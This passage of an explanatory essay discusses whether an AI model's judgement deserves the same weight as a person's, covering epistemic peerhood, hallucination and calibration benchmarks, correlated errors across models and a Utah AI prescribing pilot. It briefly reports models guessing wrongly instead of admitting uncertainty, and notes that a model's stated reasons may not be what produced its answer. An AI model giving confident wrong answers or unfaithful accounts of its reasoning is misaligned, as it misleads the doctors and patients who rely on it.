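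Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

Erdil has argued for years that research needs other inputs besides researchers. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he wrote that AI progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so a large number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. If experiments take half of a research project's time and AI can't shorten them, doing everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. If they take a tenth, the project could go at most ten times as fast.

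METR's assessment is some evidence against this view, because Mowshowitz reports that it found no bottleneck yet. But we would see a doubling in speed even if experiments took up half the time, so the doubling doesn't show how much further the speed can rise. The answer should become clearer in 2027. If the rate of improvement keeps climbing while the chip supply grows as before, Erdil's bottleneck is weaker than he thinks.

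The two forecasts also differ in what must be automated. AI research is among the easier jobs to automate because it takes place largely on computers and a program can often score its results. Even so, METR's researchers had no use for the tests that models designed. Full automation also includes the work of Nilsson's cleaner and convention planner. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman researchers to solve those problems quickly. That is possible, but learning to run a shop well requires waiting to see what customers buy, and greater intelligence would not make four months of trading pass faster.

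## Does a machine's judgement deserve the same weight as a person's?

As long as machines can't do whole jobs unsupervised, people will work alongside them and sometimes disagree with them. A doctor may think a rash is eczema while a language model classifies it as a fungal infection. If no quick test can show which is right, the doctor needs to know how much to trust the model.

### What makes someone an epistemic peer

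Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in disagreements between people. In 1982 Gary Gutting used the term "epistemic peer" for people who are alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and other qualities that help them find the truth. In 2005 Thomas Kelly added that peers must also have seen the same evidence and arguments. Two equally good historians are not peers on the date of a letter if only one of them has seen the letter.

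Under Adam Elga's 2007 definition, you count someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. This is easier to apply to machines than a definition based on personal qualities, because it requires a record of right and wrong answers and doesn't require deciding whether a language model can be honest or thorough.

Philosophers disagree about what to do when a peer disagrees with you. In an example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often in the past, but tonight one calculates $43 each and the other $45. Elga thinks each should give both answers equal weight. If you always favoured your own answer, then after a hundred such disagreements you would conclude that you had usually been right and were the better judge, even though nobody had checked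 the bills.

Thomas Kelly argued that people should believe what the evidence supports. If one friend adds up the bill correctly and gets $43 while the other makes a mistake, the figures still support $43. Kelly is right that the first friend has better grounds, but both feel equally sure, so his advice is little use to someone who doesn't know which friend they are.

Sometimes an answer is obviously wrong. If your friend says that each of you owes $450 for two pizzas, you can be confident they've made a mistake, however good their record. Likewise, someone looking at four coffee mugs on a table can ignore a model's count of five, even if it can prove theorems.

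### How much a disagreement should move you

For yes-or-no questions, how much one judge should yield to another can be calculated from their records. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. They disagree when exactly one is right. Only the better judge is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and only the other in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the better judge is right with probability 18/26, or about 69%. If both were right 80% of the time, the figure would be 50%, which is Elga's equal weight.

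After a disagreement, the better judge should lower their confidence from 90% to 69% but keep their answer. When the two judges agree, they are right about 97% of the time.

These figures depend on accuracy at a particular kind of question, so nobody is a peer in general. Suppose a model that works from photographs is right about 90% of rashes, and a doctor about 80%. For unexplained dizziness, where it helps to watch the patient walk, suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time and the model 70%. When the two disagree, the model is right 69% of the time about rashes but only 21% of the time about dizziness. The doctor could therefore sensibly defer to the model on rashes and overrule it on dizziness.

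People use track records to decide how much weight to give one another's judgement. Doing the same with a language model is harder, because its good record at diagnosing rashes is weaker evidence that it can assess moles than a dermatologist's would be.

The 69% figure also depends on the two judges' errors being independent. If the judges tend to err on the same hard cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the better judge is right in 86% of their disagreements. The weaker judge then has less to add, because the better judge also gets most of the same cases right.

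People may also be poor at recognising their equals. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, objects that philosophers apply advice from idealised cases directly to real ones, where bias affects whom people regard as a peer. A doctor who dislikes computers may underrate the model, and one impressed by fluent writing may overrate it. Both would do better to count how often the model is right.

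### Peer, expert or instrument?

A nurse who thinks a patient feels cool will still believe a thermometer that reads 39°C. Nobody calls the thermometer the nurse's peer, so giving a device's output more weight than one's own opinion does not make the device a peer in the ordinary sense.

Philosophers have begun to ask whether an AI can be a person's epistemic peer, as Murcia Carbonell (2024) does in *¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?* One argument against is that the usual definitions of a peer don't fit. Intelligence and freedom from bias are hard to compare even between two people, and it is unclear what it would mean for a person and a model to have them equally. The two also rarely have the same evidence. For example, a model may have read far more medicine than a doctor, but the doctor may have smelled alcohol on the patient's breath.

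On the other side, some philosophers argue that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert in the full human sense, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Language models give this view some support because, unlike a thermometer, they can take objections into account. If a doctor tells a model that the patient has just returned from Ghana, it may change its diagnosis or point out a symptom the doctor missed. Its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, although people also give reasons they thought of afterwards. The doctor can still check whether the model's reasons are good.

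Elga's definition avoids much of this dispute, since a model whose record matched a person's would count as a peer whatever else it is. That seems enough for deciding what to believe. The definition would also make a thermometer the nurse's peer at judging fevers if the two were equally reliable, which sounds odd but does no harm.

TORCH's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* questions whether doctors need to settle who has authority. It points out that those who favour the machine and those who favour the physician both treat disagreement as a problem to overcome. The earlier calculation with two judges shows why disagreement can be useful. The judges disagree in 26% of cases. If they sent those cases to a specialist who was always right, errors would remain only in the 2% of all cases where both judges were wrong, compared with 10% for the better judge alone. Nobody has to decide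 which of the two to believe, but the method needs a good specialist and the time to consult one.

A machine's trustworthiness can be measured, and it is separate from whether people trust the machine. In an abstract for a conference at UC Irvine (2026), the philosopher Annalisa Coliva complains that accounts of trust based on relationships between people often confuse trust with trustworthiness.

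### Knowing when not to answer

A colleague who admits when they don't know something is easier to work with than one who always has an answer. Researchers call a person or machine calibrated if about 70% of the claims they rate as 70% likely turn out to be true, and the same holds at other levels of confidence.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses to measure a related ability. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. The model has no search engine and is told to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

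One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. Another language model marks the answers. It grades 24.8 as correct, 25 as partly correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as "not attempted". The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

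The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, because the formula leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 6 wrongly and declines the other 4. Its hallucination rate is 60%, although it answered only 6% of the questions wrongly. A model that got 40 right and 6 wrong and declined 54 would have a rate of 10% with the same number of wrong answers.

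In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The October figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 are derived from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

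| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | Not given | About 12% to 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 57% | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | About 65% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | About 2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has a range because Artificial Analysis ranks its accuracy second to Fable's but doesn't give the figure, so its accuracy lies between Opus's and Fable's.

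Fable gives the most correct answers, but it usually guesses when it lacks the answer. Argon attempts far fewer questions and is rarely wrong. Which is the better adviser depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On these figures, Carbon becomes more useful than Fable once a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong drug dose probably does that much harm, but a wrong suggestion for where to look in a library probably doesn't.

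The hallucination rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate was 15% on the previous question set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI listed a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its launch page, changed it to 2% on the day of release, and later changed it back. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at about 50%.

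The benchmark was built to compare models, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how human experts would do, so nobody knows what rate would make a model a person's equal. Other research suggests that the human standard is low. In the 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. About 40% of the ranges missed the true value, when only 2% should have.

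Professionals can also be overconfident about their own work. In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases to diagnose. The physicians were right about 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Weather forecasters do much better at judging the chance of rain, probably because they learn the next day whether they were right.

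These studies asked people how sure they were, while AA-Omniscience lets models decline to answer, so the results can't be compared directly. The studies do weaken the assumption that a person would know when not to answer. Researchers could test that assumption by giving lawyers and engineers the benchmark's questions, both in their own fields and in others, with the same instructions the models receive. Most lawyers would probably decline a question about coal coke.

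### When nine judges count as two

A second opinion is worth having only if it can be right when the first is wrong. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Three copies of one judge that always give the same answer are still right only 80% of the time.

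Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculates that the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

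Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel has 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figures for people range from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of items.

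The comparison with people is not quite fair, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models disagreed with that majority, the people may sometimes have been wrong. But the models also had only about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that this was more common among more accurate models. The models in both studies are older than Astra, so the current figures could differ.

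Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

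If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 8.8% of the time if the correlation is 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared mistakes rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

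Some shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, they can't be distinguished from two models that are right without an answer key.

A hospital that gets the same diagnosis from three chatbots has learned much less than it would from three independent doctors who agreed. But a model that makes different mistakes from a doctor may give that doctor a better second opinion than its accuracy alone suggests. Hospitals could measure this by recording both diagnoses before either is shared, because a doctor who reads the model's answer first is no longer an independent judge.

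Shared errors matter more for machines because so many people use the same model. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug may harm that doctor's patients, but the same mistake in a popular model could reach patients in thousands of clinics on the same day. Doctors who compared their models' answers would not discover the mistake, because the answers would all be the same.

### Must a peer answer for its judgement?

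A doctor has to explain their diagnosis if a patient or a court asks, and may lose their licence if it was careless. A language model can produce an explanation, but it has no licence or savings to lose.

None of the three definitions of an epistemic peer requires accountability. An anonymous forecaster who is right as often as you are is your peer by Elga's standard, even if nobody could hold them to account. But some philosophers think these definitions leave out part of investigating something together. On their view, colleagues owe one another reasons, and someone who treats a colleague's objection as just another instrument reading is not treating the colleague as an equal.

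How much weight a machine's judgement deserves depends on the decision. A doctor deciding what to believe needs to know how often the model is right, which doesn't depend on whether anyone could sue it. Deciding who may sign the prescription depends on accountability, because a patient who is harmed needs someone to explain what happened and compensate them. A machine could be a person's peer in accuracy while a person or company answers for what it does.

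Accountability also gives people a reason to be careful, which is partly why patients trust doctors whose records they have never seen. A good record can partly justify the same trust in a machine. Researchers can run a model on 10,000 old cases in an afternoon, a test no doctor could take.

But that record applies only to the version they tested. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software because it left out key facts more often. A hospital that trusted the older version would have had to check the new one from the beginning.

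Dina Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, describes AI as a kind of "epistemic plug" in people's moral decisions, and approaches responsibility from the point of view of the person deciding. The awkward case from that point of view is a doctor who signs off on a model's recommendation without being able to check it. The doctor is then formally accountable for a judgement that someone or something else made.

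### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing one way to extend trust gradually. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a price starting at $4.99 a month and three stages of physician review.

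| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Newly qualified doctors also work under supervision that loosens with experience. But a doctor's licence covers thousands of conditions, while Nolla's AI has permission for one. That limit is sensible because machines' abilities are so uneven. Utah approved separate pilots for prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

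Utah has given a machine some authority to prescribe without treating it as an accountable professional. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Its terms of use may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The agreement runs for 12 months from launch, and the company may not imply that the state endorses its technology.

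The review stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). If they find none among 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for a mild skin cream, since most errors would mean a few weeks of the wrong treatment, but it would not be good enough for a drug that can damage the liver.

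Weekly sampling is an even weaker check. Suppose the AI makes a serious error with one patient in 200 and a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. The chance of finding an error in a given week is about 10%, so finding the first would take around ten weeks on average. If an update made the AI worse, many patients could receive the wrong treatment before anyone noticed, unless the company went back to checking every prescription whenever it changed the model.
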